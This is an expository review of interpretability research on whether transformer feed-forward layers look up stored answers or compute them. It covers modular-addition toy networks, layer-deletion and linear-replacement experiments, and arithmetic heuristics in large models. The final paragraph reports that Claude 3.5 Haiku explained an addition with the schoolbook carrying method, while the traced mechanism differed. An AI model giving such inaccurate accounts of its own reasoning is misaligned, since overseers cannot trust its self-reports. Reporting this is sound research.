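A layer that can square weighted sums can therefore form products. In the clock example, x = cos 240° = −0.5 and y = cos 180° = −1 give (2.25 − 0.25)/4 = 0.5. ReLU is not a square, but a group of ReLU neurons can approximate one over a limited range. The simplest group is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z| and has the same symmetry as z². (A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input, so it doesn't need this detour.)

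He and colleagues showed that this symmetry is what matters. They trained a network with ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |z|, z² or z⁴, accuracy stayed at 100%. With z or z³, which lack the symmetry, it fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. The network had seen all the pairs in training, so the evidence that it learned a rule comes from the swap rather than from its accuracy alone. The same swap would break the table of digit pairs, because with |z| in place of ReLU, the neuron for (7, 3) would also fire for the 81 pairs that have neither a 7 in first place nor a 3 in second.

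In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, attention brings the two numbers, a and b, together at the equals sign and also does some of the multiplying. Each head's attention to a number varies as a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies this attention by the content it copies. Two of the four heads multiply in this way, each for one frequency, and the other two mostly strengthen the signal. The feed-forward layer does the rest of the multiplying, and weighted sums of its activations closely match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for all five frequencies.

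This network is therefore not a pure test of the feed-forward layer. *The Clock and the Pizza* provides a better one (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the Zhong and colleagues who compared attention with associative memory). In one of its networks, attention is fixed to give both numbers equal weight, so it can only average the two vectors. The feed-forward layer must therefore do all the nonlinear computation. The network still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly.

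Zhong and colleagues call its method the pizza algorithm and the original one the clock algorithm. On a clock face, the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, or 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is again 60°, or 2 o'clock. In general,

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the same holds for the sines. The midpoint has half the total angle, up to a reversal of direction, and the feed-forward layer has to double it. For 11 + 3, which is also 2 modulo 12, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30°, and doubling gives 60° once more. Absolute values are enough for a rough doubling, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t, and four ReLU neurons can compute this.

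The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 0. The score is weak for pairs that are nearly opposite, because it is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Using several circles helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

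Researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switch from one to the other as attention becomes more flexible. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each design and found almost no difference between fixed and flexible attention. In both, the neurons receive something very close to the sum of the two vectors. They conclude that the pure clock does not occur in practice. This seems to conflict with the two multiplying heads in the original network, although the moduli and training settings differ enough that both findings could be right. If their result holds more generally, the feed-forward layer performs nearly all of the nonlinear computation even when attention could contribute, which strengthens the case that feed-forward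 layers compute.

### Each neuron as a slice of an integral

Zhong and colleagues ran the feed-forward layer on every pair and found that it doubles the angle, but they did not explain how a trained layer does this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained it from the weights of networks with fixed attention.

Almost every neuron works mainly with one frequency, and the neurons that share a frequency differ in phase, meaning how far their wave is shifted around the circle. A neuron with phase φ has an activation proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b. It adds to the score of each candidate c an amount proportional to this activation times cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, and this is where the doubling comes from. If there were a neuron for every possible phase, their contributions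 would add up to an integral over the full circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is the score that the rule requires. In the main network studied, neighbouring phases for one frequency were about 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies a little over a hundred neurons for that frequency. The layer therefore estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the value of the curve at that neuron's phase.

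With squares instead of ReLU, the contribution of a single neuron has an exact form, which He and colleagues give. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, it is proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ).

Only the cos(w(a + b − c)) term points to the right answer. The other terms depend on the neuron's phase and cancel out when the phases are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among biased voters.

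These neurons fit the content claim reasonably well. Each neuron's key responds to a region of a circle, and its value is a wave over the possible answers. Both are easy to describe once one knows to look for waves. The storage claim fails because no neuron stores the answer to any sum.

The factor that depends on a − b affects the output scores. He and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the network also raises the scores of 2a and 2b, by half as much as it raises the score of the right answer. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the highest score goes to 14, and the next highest to 16 and 12. There is no reason to expect a table of sums to favour 16 and 12 over other wrong answers.

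The networks with fixed attention also partly make up for the weakness with opposite numbers. Most neurons carry a fainter wave at twice their main frequency, and doubling the frequency puts opposite numbers at the same point on the circle. The fainter wave therefore adds to the right answer's score where the main wave fades. With this correction, the clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the network's scores, while the pizza formula explains 86%.

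### What a proof adds

When Yip and colleagues ran their main network on every pair, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. This small difference makes the account plausible, but measuring it required trying every input, which is also how one could check a lookup table. They therefore asked how much they could prove from the weights without running the network on the pairs.

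The curve under the rectangles is never steeper than 2, so the error from a rectangle of known width and position is limited, whatever a, b and c are. Adding up these worst-case errors over the neurons, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double, gives one limit on the error for all inputs. The work needed to calculate this limit grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. Running the layer on every pair takes far more work, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the modulus.

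The limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. Any limit below 100% is informative, because a layer that output nothing would be off by 100%.

This is the compression test in a strict form. A table of unrelated entries allows no such shortcut, because finding a wrong entry could require reading them all. The proof works only because the neurons follow a common pattern, so it shows that the integral describes the weights and doesn't just happen to match the outputs. The proven limit on the error is still fairly weak. It is more than ten times the measured error and doesn't by itself guarantee that the right answer gets the highest score. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel.

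The account also doesn't fit every network equally well. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had neurons that all read and wrote the same main frequency. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

### Why training gives up the table

The network first memorises its training pairs and later learns a rule. Nanda and colleagues tracked this change by removing the five frequencies from the output scores of earlier versions of the network and measuring how much worse each version did on the training pairs. For about the first 1,400 training passes, the network did not depend on these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, although the loss on unseen pairs had not yet fallen. The network was gradually switching from recalling answers to computing them. The remaining memorised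 answers disappeared only afterwards, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

Their explanation is that weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights during training, favoured the rule over a table. A table needs more weight the more pairs it has to hold, whereas the rule needs the same amount for any number of pairs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a similar account also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

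*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial account of how the resources the rule needs grow with the modulus. It compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on that circle, and only the right answer is among those numbers on every circle. The number of circles needed for a clear result grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as does the number found in trained networks, while a table of pairs grows with the square of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues can't yet say how many neurons each circle needs, so the number of circles doesn't fully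 measure the resources required.

Addition is not the only operation that networks learn this way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) kept the original design and settings but changed the task to multiplication modulo 113. The network memorised its training pairs by about pass 500 and succeeded on the unseen ones between passes 9,000 and 14,000. (Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition once each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a fixed base to get it.)

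### How much toy models can show

The main objection is that a network trained on one small task may have little in common with a language model. Nanda and colleagues concede that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their analysis required a great deal of manual work. The training conditions also favour learning a rule, because every example follows the same one, the whole network is free to learn it, and strong weight decay penalises memorisation. A language model has to learn an enormous number of facts that follow no rule, using the same weights it uses for everything else.

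When Zhong and colleagues varied width and attention in small networks, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had cleanly circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% in networks with two to four layers. Their standard for a clean circle was strict, so some of the others may well use waves in a messier form. All of these networks solved the task on held-out pairs, which is evidence that they learned some rule, but nobody has described that rule as fully for the networks without clean circles.

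A transformer doesn't seem to need thousands of repetitions of the same examples to learn a rule for addition, which matters because language models rarely get such repetition. Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition, with fresh random sums at every step. There are ten billion possible pairs, so almost every sum was new to the model, and it learned the task without a separate memorising phase.

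Some evidence suggests that the mechanism persists in a more complicated setting. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a compositional task that includes modular addition. In the feed-forward layer of its second block, the input to one neuron matched the wave predicted for frequency 11 almost perfectly. The model is still small, however, and a match for one neuron is far from a full analysis. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that others have found similar wave-like features in pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

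The small networks trained on modular addition don't show how often feed-forward layers in language models compute. But they refute the claim that a feed-forward layer must work by lookup because of how it is built. Their layers are standard ReLU layers with keys and values like any others, and the networks learned the rule through gradient descent without anyone programming it in.

The experiments also show that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the rule. In the original set-up, networks that saw at least 60% of the pairs learned it straight away. Those that saw only 10% or 20% were still memorising after 40,000 passes, and so was a network trained without weight decay.

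## The view that it depends on the layer and the task

A model could store athletes' sports in a few early feed-forward layers, add numbers in later ones, and do something else in the last few. No single description would then fit every layer, and it would be more useful to ask which layers do what, and on which inputs. The small networks trained on modular addition show that one layer can do both lookup and computation, since the same network memorised answers early in training and followed a rule later.

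The view that a feed-forward layer's role depends on the layer and the task is useful only if it predicts how that role varies. In one version, the role depends on the layer's depth in the model. In another, it depends on the input, so the same layer may do very little for most tokens and something essential for a few.

### Four stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of how layers' roles change with depth. The researchers deleted one block at a time, or swapped two neighbouring blocks, in trained GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them, then compared the predictions with those of the intact model. Across most layers, the altered model's top token matched the intact model's 72% to 95% of the time. Swapping middle blocks did less damage than deleting one, which would be surprising if each layer carried out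 one step of a long computation and the next layer needed the result.

Changes at the ends of the stack do more damage. Deleting or swapping the first block left every model almost unable to predict the next token, and swapping the last two blocks was about as bad in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had earlier reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

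Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on five model families and proposed four stages. In the first, detokenization, early attention layers combine the tokens of a word or name. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, could partly read this process off GPT-2's attention weights. Some feed-forward neurons in this stage also fire for particular token sequences. In the second stage, feature engineering, the middle layers determine what the words mean in context. Probes that test whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences are most accurate around the middle of the stack, although the logit lens still shows great uncertainty about the next token there. Lad and colleagues rely on earlier work to place the feed-forward layers' store of facts in this stage.

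In the third stage, prediction ensembling, feed-forward neurons begin to favour particular next tokens. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if its value vector strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. Such neurons appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85% of its depth. In GPT-2 XL, a probe that read a group of prediction neurons was better at predicting whether the next token would end in "-ing" than a probe on any one of them.

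The last stage is residual sharpening. Suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers, and the feed-forward outputs grow larger. Running a group of later layers twice made the model's predictions more confident.

The evidence about feed-forward layers is much better for the last two stages than for the first two. Lad and colleagues classified neurons by their value vectors, but their deletions removed attention and feed-forward layers together, so the damage can't be attributed to either one alone. They also describe the stage boundaries as approximate and say that several stages may overlap in one layer.

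The larger problem is that the four stages describe the jobs layers do at different depths, and either lookup or computation could do most of those jobs. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, which sounds a lot like a lookup table. But a neuron that promotes "-ing" could be returning a stored continuation or outputting the result of a grammatical rule.

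### Different tasks, different layers

If layers specialise, removing one should hurt some tasks much more than others. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports this pattern in versions of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Removing one of a few critical layers cut accuracy on mathematical problems by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, removing the layer that mattered most cut accuracy by only 10% to 30%.

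This could mean that mathematics happens in a few layers while facts are spread over many. It could also reflect the tests, because a worked solution has many steps and one mistake can spoil it, while a trivia answer is usually a few words. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama 3.1-8B on multiple-choice problems. Removing early layers lowered accuracy by at most 6 to 8 percentage points, and removing some middle layers also lowered it. The two studies used nearly the same model but disagree about how concentrated its mathematics is.

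A stronger experiment measures how disabling each task's components affects both tasks. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) identified components that were more active in one task or the other and disabled each set in turn. Disabling the recall components reduced recall by 15% and performance on linguistic puzzles by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components reduced puzzle performance by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling an equal number of random components reduced both by about 2%.

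That is good evidence for some division of labour, but the components included attention heads, so the result isn't about feed-forward layers alone. The division also doesn't follow depth closely. Fifteen layers between 3 and 25 counted as specialised for recall, and only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, although under the stage account layers 1 and 2 should be assembling words.

### Replacing a layer with a matrix

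Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested feed-forward layers on their own. For each layer he recorded inputs x_i and outputs FF(x_i) on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then found the matrix A and constant vector b that minimise

Σ_i ‖FF(x_i) − (A x_i + b)‖²,

with a small penalty on large weights. He put Ax + b in place of the layer and measured the rise in perplexity on other Wikipedia text. The replacement has no neurons and no σ, so it is purely linear.

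| Model | Layers tested (numbered from 0) | Cheapest to replace | Most expensive to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1 to 23 | layer 8: 1.6% | layer 23: 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | layer 5: 0.4% | layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5: 8.6% | layer 2: 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12: 3.1% | layer 6: 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6: 7.4% | layer 2: 31.7% |
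| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | layer 10: 1.9% | layer 0: 513% |

Balogh says that one or two layers in each model are critical and the rest are largely linear. This description fits GPT-2 and the largest Pythia model quite well. It fits Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B less well, because making even the least affected layer he tested in those models linear worsened performance by more than 7%.

These results come from replacing one layer at a time. Balogh also replaced several layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear ones and fine-tuned the rest, and found that he could replace five without hurting performance on Wikipedia text. With longer fine-tuning, a version with four linear layers performed 13.5% better than the original model, and he concluded that the nonlinear layers had been "actively harmful". That conclusion is too strong, because fine-tuning the original model for just as long improved it by 14.8%.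 Only a version that could still use the nonlinear layers when needed improved more, by 17.3%.

### Which tokens need the full layer

Balogh also trained a gate, unrelated to the gates inside gated feed-forward layers, that chooses between the matrix and the full layer at each token position. He first computed how much the matrix raised the prediction error at each position, and labelled the half of positions with the smallest increases as safe. The gate is a classifier trained to identify safe positions from a weighted sum of the layer's input. The model uses Ax + b at the positions the gate classifies as safe.

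In GPT-2 models, the gate sent 25% to 56% of positions to the matrix, and perplexity rose by less than 1%. This small increase is weak evidence that the gate chooses positions well. Using the matrix at every position in layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 1.6%, so using it at a random 40% of positions should raise perplexity by only about 0.6%. Given one safe position and one unsafe one, the gate ranks them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

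This works because the increase in error varies so much between positions. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was only 0.003. For the worst 5% of positions it was 0.45 or more, enough to cut the probability of the right token by at least a third. Most of the nonlinearity's contribution in this layer therefore goes to a small minority of positions.

Balogh found that the word itself does not reliably predict whether the full layer is needed, although his gate at first seemed to separate words like "the" and "of" from the rest. He listed 221 tokens that had needed layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles and measured them again in others. Of the tokens he found again, only 31.5% still needed it, and the correlation between the old and new measurements was 0.04. On fiction, the correlation was slightly negative. Thirteen properties of the token and its position, including word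 frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how much a token needed the full layer.

Some of this instability must be noise. The list required only ten occurrences of a token, and the harm varies so much between positions that one bad position can dominate an average of ten. But the conclusion that a token's identity is a poor guide seems sound, and it counts against the simple picture that each word either has an entry in the layer or doesn't. Balogh's further claim that context decides is less well supported. At the last layer, a gate given only what earlier layers had added to the token's embedding ranked a safe and an unsafe position correctly 60.5% of the time, against 56.7% for a gate given only the embedding. Neither is much better than the 50% expected by chance.

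*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), a follow-up on GPT-2 Small, found a better predictor inside the last layer, in seven neurons that are active for most tokens. Removing the whole feed-forward layer raised perplexity by 10.1% at positions where all seven were active, and by 43.3% at the roughly 2% of positions where none was. This supports the version of the divided view in which a layer's work depends on the input. However, the clean pattern did not reappear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, and Balogh suggests it may result from the small model's limited width.

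### What a cheap replacement means

If a layer is close to linear on most text, it isn't acting there as a table of sharply matched keys, because a matrix can't tell the names Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan from the swapped pairs Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. It also isn't doing anything like the multiplication of waves that modular addition requires. A defender of the memory view could reply that a Hebbian memory is also a matrix, but this repeats the algebraic claim, since every matrix can be written as a sum of stored pairs.

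The failure of a linear replacement does not show that a layer computes its answers rather than looking them up. A lookup table and a two-neuron rule for finding the larger of two digits give the same outputs on all 100 pairs, so they have the same best linear replacement. It explains 79% of the variation in the answers, but after rounding it is right for only 32 pairs. For example, it gives 6.25 for 7 and 3, and 11.85 for 9 and 9.

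Across all of Balogh's experiments, replacing a feed-forward layer with a linear map does the most damage at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B. Yet a table with one vector per token would reproduce that layer's output exactly, because the output depends only on the current token. Attention and feed-forward layers in a Pythia block work in parallel from the same input, and at layer 0 that input is just the current token's embedding.

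The 513% figure may also be inflated. A passage of 10,000 tokens repeats many words, so the fit at this layer had perhaps a few thousand distinct inputs for learning 2,560 weights per output. That is very little data, and a bad fit would raise perplexity too.

Replacing a layer with a matrix may also raise perplexity only slightly because the layer adds little to the residual stream, even if its output is highly nonlinear. Balogh offers this as a possible explanation for the middle layers. Averaging can also hide the effect on rare inputs. If one token in a thousand were the answer to a sum, and the matrix made the right answer 150 times less likely, perplexity over the whole text would rise by only about 0.5%, so a layer the model needs for arithmetic could look like one of the most dispensable.

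### Newer designs

Balogh tested no gated models, and his largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. In the closest replication, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted linear maps to every feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and the small gated model llama-160m. In llama-160m, the best linear map explained at least 90% of the variation in the outputs of layers 0, 3 and 11, and 37% to 59% in the other layers.

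Whipp found that a linear map can fit a layer closely and still do serious harm when it replaces that layer. The map for layer 0 of llama-160m explained 96% of the variation, yet using it raised perplexity by 76 from a starting value of about 41. In GPT-2 Small, the map for layer 2 explained 99.6%, but almost all of that came from one direction with enormous variance, and it explained only 16% for the median component of the output. The maps for layers 5 to 9 of GPT-2 Small explained just 22% to 40%, although Balogh found that replacing the middle layers of the larger GPT-2 models had little effect on performance. "Near-linear" can therefore mean at least two things, that a linear map fits the layer closely or that replacing the layer with one does little harm, and the second is not good evidence of the first.

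Whipp's results also fit poorly with any account in which a layer's role depends only on its depth. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but the linear map explains 95% of layer 1 in one and 45% in the other. Each model's profile stayed much the same on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, so the difference seems to come from what each network learned.

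The evidence for larger gated models is only suggestive. In two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, Whipp's linear maps explained 4% to 7% of the variation, and for the median component they did worse than a constant guess. The best possible linear map can't do worse than a constant, so the poor fit is probably due more to too little data than to the layers themselves. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev and Ali (2025) removed up to 25% of several large language models by replacing whole blocks with a linear map, and kept about 90% of the models' performance. The blocks include attention, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the feed-forward layers.

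In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained gated models from scratch with feed-forward layers in only some of the blocks, widening those layers to keep the total number of parameters the same. In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, placing the feed-forward layers in the middle 70% of blocks improved average results by 1.3% over the standard design, compared with 0.7% for the first 70% and 0.5% for the last 70%. The middle arrangement improved results on a test of factual recall by 3.1%.

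Balogh recommends nearly the opposite, with large nonlinear layers at both ends and small or linear ones in the middle. The findings are compatible, though, because a trained model can depend heavily on whatever its first layer learned, while a model trained without that layer learns to do the work elsewhere. If so, which layer does which work is partly an accident of training, and a description of one model's layers may not apply to another.

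### Where the views part

Averages over ordinary text can't decide between the three views. They give different answers to more specific questions, which researchers have studied neuron by neuron or by editing weights:

- Do the neurons that large models use for arithmetic return stored answers, or do they combine partial results that also work for new sums?
- When a word or name is split over several tokens, does the model fetch an entry for the whole or compose it from the pieces?
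- Do keys match only patterns in the text, or do some respond to relations between features, such as one number being larger than another?
- Do values always add content, such as a fact or a likely next word, or do some only adjust confidence or erase what earlier layers wrote?
- Can researchers remove what a model has memorised from its feed-forward weights and leave its other abilities intact?

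## Arithmetic in large models: neurons that match number patterns

A language model that completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 might have stored that answer, might apply a rule for subtraction, or might do something in between. Researchers who examined individual neurons in several models found that the ones that matter for the answer match number patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180. The keys and values of these neurons are much easier to interpret than those of the neurons used to recall athletes' sports, which fits the view that feed-forward layers act as memory. However, each neuron contributes to thousands of different problems, which is harder to reconcile with that view.

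### From the numbers to the last position

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) used activation patching to find where a model produces its answer. The researchers asked GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" They then replaced the output of one layer at one position with the corresponding output from a question with different numbers, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the second question's answer.

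The first feed-forward layer mattered at the positions of the two numbers. Attention layers 11 to 18 and the feed-forward layers around layer 20 mattered at the last position of the question. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the end of the question, where later feed-forward layers produce the answer.

A late layer could also affect the answer just by passing on information about the numbers in the question. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a layer's output between these questions should have little effect if the output carries information about the answer, but about as much effect as with different answers if it carries information about the numbers. In GPT-J, the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all feed-forward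 layers (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed, and 4.4% when they were the same. Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B showed similar drops.

The same late layers had a share of only 8.7% when GPT-J had to repeat a number from the question, so their role in arithmetic isn't explained just by the answer being a number. For facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, their share was 4.2%, and most of the effect came from early layers at the position of the subject. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the entries of layer 19's output vector by their effect on each task. The top 400 for arithmetic and the top 400 for facts overlapped no more than expected by chance. However, later work on weights rather than activations found that the two tasks do share components.

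These experiments show where in GPT-J arithmetic happens, but not how. Every result above would be the same if the model stored a complete table of sums in layers 19 and 20.

### Following 226 − 68 through the model

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied what the neurons in these layers do in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used bare problems in all four operations, with numbers up to 300. Most of their detailed results concern Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Each number in these problems, including the answer, is a single token for this model, so it must produce the whole answer in one step.

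They first patched whole layers and single attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that copy information independently). Nearly all the feed-forward layers mattered, but very few heads did. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. To test whether these components explain the model's answers, the researchers replaced the output of everything else with its average over many arithmetic problems and computed the faithfulness

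F = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none).

Here s is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token. The subscripts stand for a model with only the chosen components intact, with none intact, and with all intact. F averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Since the chosen components included every feed-forward layer, this result mostly shows how little attention is needed.

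Nikankin and colleagues focused on layer 16 onwards, where a linear probe could first read the answer accurately at the last position. In each of these layers, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their averages. Faithfulness remained high. They analysed each operation separately because roughly 45% of the important neurons were specific to one operation.

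For "226 − 68 =", the first relevant neurons fire in the first layer, at the positions of the two numbers. Neuron 7101 fires for numbers above 100, so it fires for 226. Neuron 8969 fires for numbers that end in 8, so it fires for 68. A head in layer 2 copies the minus sign to the position of the equals sign, and heads in layers 15 and 16 copy information about the two numbers to the same position. In layer 24, neuron 12439 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

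That helps 158, but it helps 30 wrong answers as well. The model needs other neurons that match other properties of the result, and their contributions add up. Suppose that one more neuron promotes results ending in 8 and another promotes results with a 5 in the tens place:

| Candidate answer | Promoted by "150 to 180" | Promoted by "ends in 8" | Promoted by "5 in the tens place" |
|---|---|---|---|
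| 158 | yes | yes | yes |
| 157 | yes | no | yes |
| 168 | yes | yes | no |
| 258 | no | yes | yes |
| 148 | no | yes | no |

No other number gets all three contributions. The two extra neurons are invented, but the researchers' catalogue includes both kinds. It lists neurons for ranges, remainders, digit patterns, pairs of equal numbers and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. Many neurons should contribute nothing to this problem. For example, neuron 8806 in layer 30 fires when the two numbers are equal and promotes 0, and neuron 1647 in layer 29 fires for results divisible by 8, which 158 is not.

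Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers, and its value promotes matching answers, as with the range from 150 to 180. An indirect heuristic depends on only one number, and its value often provides information for later layers. For instance, neuron 360 in layer 16 responds to an 8 in the second number, but the tokens that score highest for its value are 369, 271 and 761. These tokens look like noise under the logit lens, as is common in middle layers.

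To classify a neuron, the researchers listed the problems that fit a pattern and compared them with an equally long list of the problems on which the neuron was most active. For direct heuristics, they weighted the activation by how much the neuron's value favoured the right answer. The neuron counted as an instance of the heuristic if the two lists shared at least 60% of their problems. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic.

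The 60% threshold is stricter for some patterns than for others. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that fired at random would reach about 50% on that pattern, but close to 0% on a narrow one such as "the result ends in 64". The 91% figure therefore includes some very convincing matches and some less convincing ones.

### Removing the heuristics

If a neuron contributes through its pattern, removing it should reduce accuracy more on problems that fit the pattern than on others. Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the pattern and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95% on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. The model kept most of its accuracy partly because several heuristics support each answer, and partly because some neurons do not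 fire for problems that fit their pattern.

In a second experiment, the researchers identified the heuristics that should apply to each problem and removed some of the neurons belonging to them. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. The researchers could predict which neurons a problem depends on from just its two numbers and its answer, which is good evidence that the patterns they identified affect the model's answers rather than merely happening to fit.

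The model seems to make mistakes because its heuristics support the right answer too weakly, rather than because they are missing. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. A simple table would fail because an entry was absent or wrong, whereas here the right answer can lose narrowly even when many neurons match the problem. The samples are small and the difference is slight, so this is only weak evidence against a table.

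Nikankin and colleagues also analysed checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, saved copies from different points in its training. The final model's heuristics appeared gradually, and at each earlier checkpoint they accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution from that checkpoint's heuristics. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. These results don't suggest that Pythia went through a change like the one in small networks that learn modular addition, which memorise their training pairs before they learn a rule.

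That comparison is limited, because the analysis starts at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. An earlier memorising stage could have come and gone. Pythia-6.9B is also a poor calculator, with 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correct at the end of training. (It gets 75% of divisions right, but the answer to half of those problems is 0 once one drops the remainder.)

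### Neither an algorithm nor a list of answers

Nikankin and colleagues treat the neurons they study as key-value memories, whose keys match numerical patterns and whose values hold plausible answers. Yet they conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", and elsewhere describe the mechanism as a combination of many memorised rules. These statements are compatible because the neurons store links between patterns and plausible answers, not whole problems with their answers. Neuron 12439, for example, is useful for all 4,216 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and a result from 150 to 180.

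The models also lack a compact rule. A model that narrows down answers with neurons for particular ranges needs more neurons as the numbers grow, as does the layer that finds the larger of two digits with one neuron per threshold.

Naming the pattern also doesn't explain how a neuron comes to fire for 226 − 68 and 300 − 140, but not for 226 − 168. Neither number alone determines whether it fires. If the residual stream represents the size of each number along some direction, the neuron's key can compute the difference by giving the first number a positive weight and the second a negative one. The key would then be doing part of the subtraction itself. Alternatively, earlier layers may have already computed a rough result that the key responds to.

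Weighted sums of this kind work for a number's rough size but not for its last digit, which returns to 0 every ten numbers, so the model needs another method for the last digit.

### A table for last digits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers.

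They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly. In it, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum to select the right one. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, and the model can reach it without carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

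When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Its explanation therefore can't be used to identify the mechanism.

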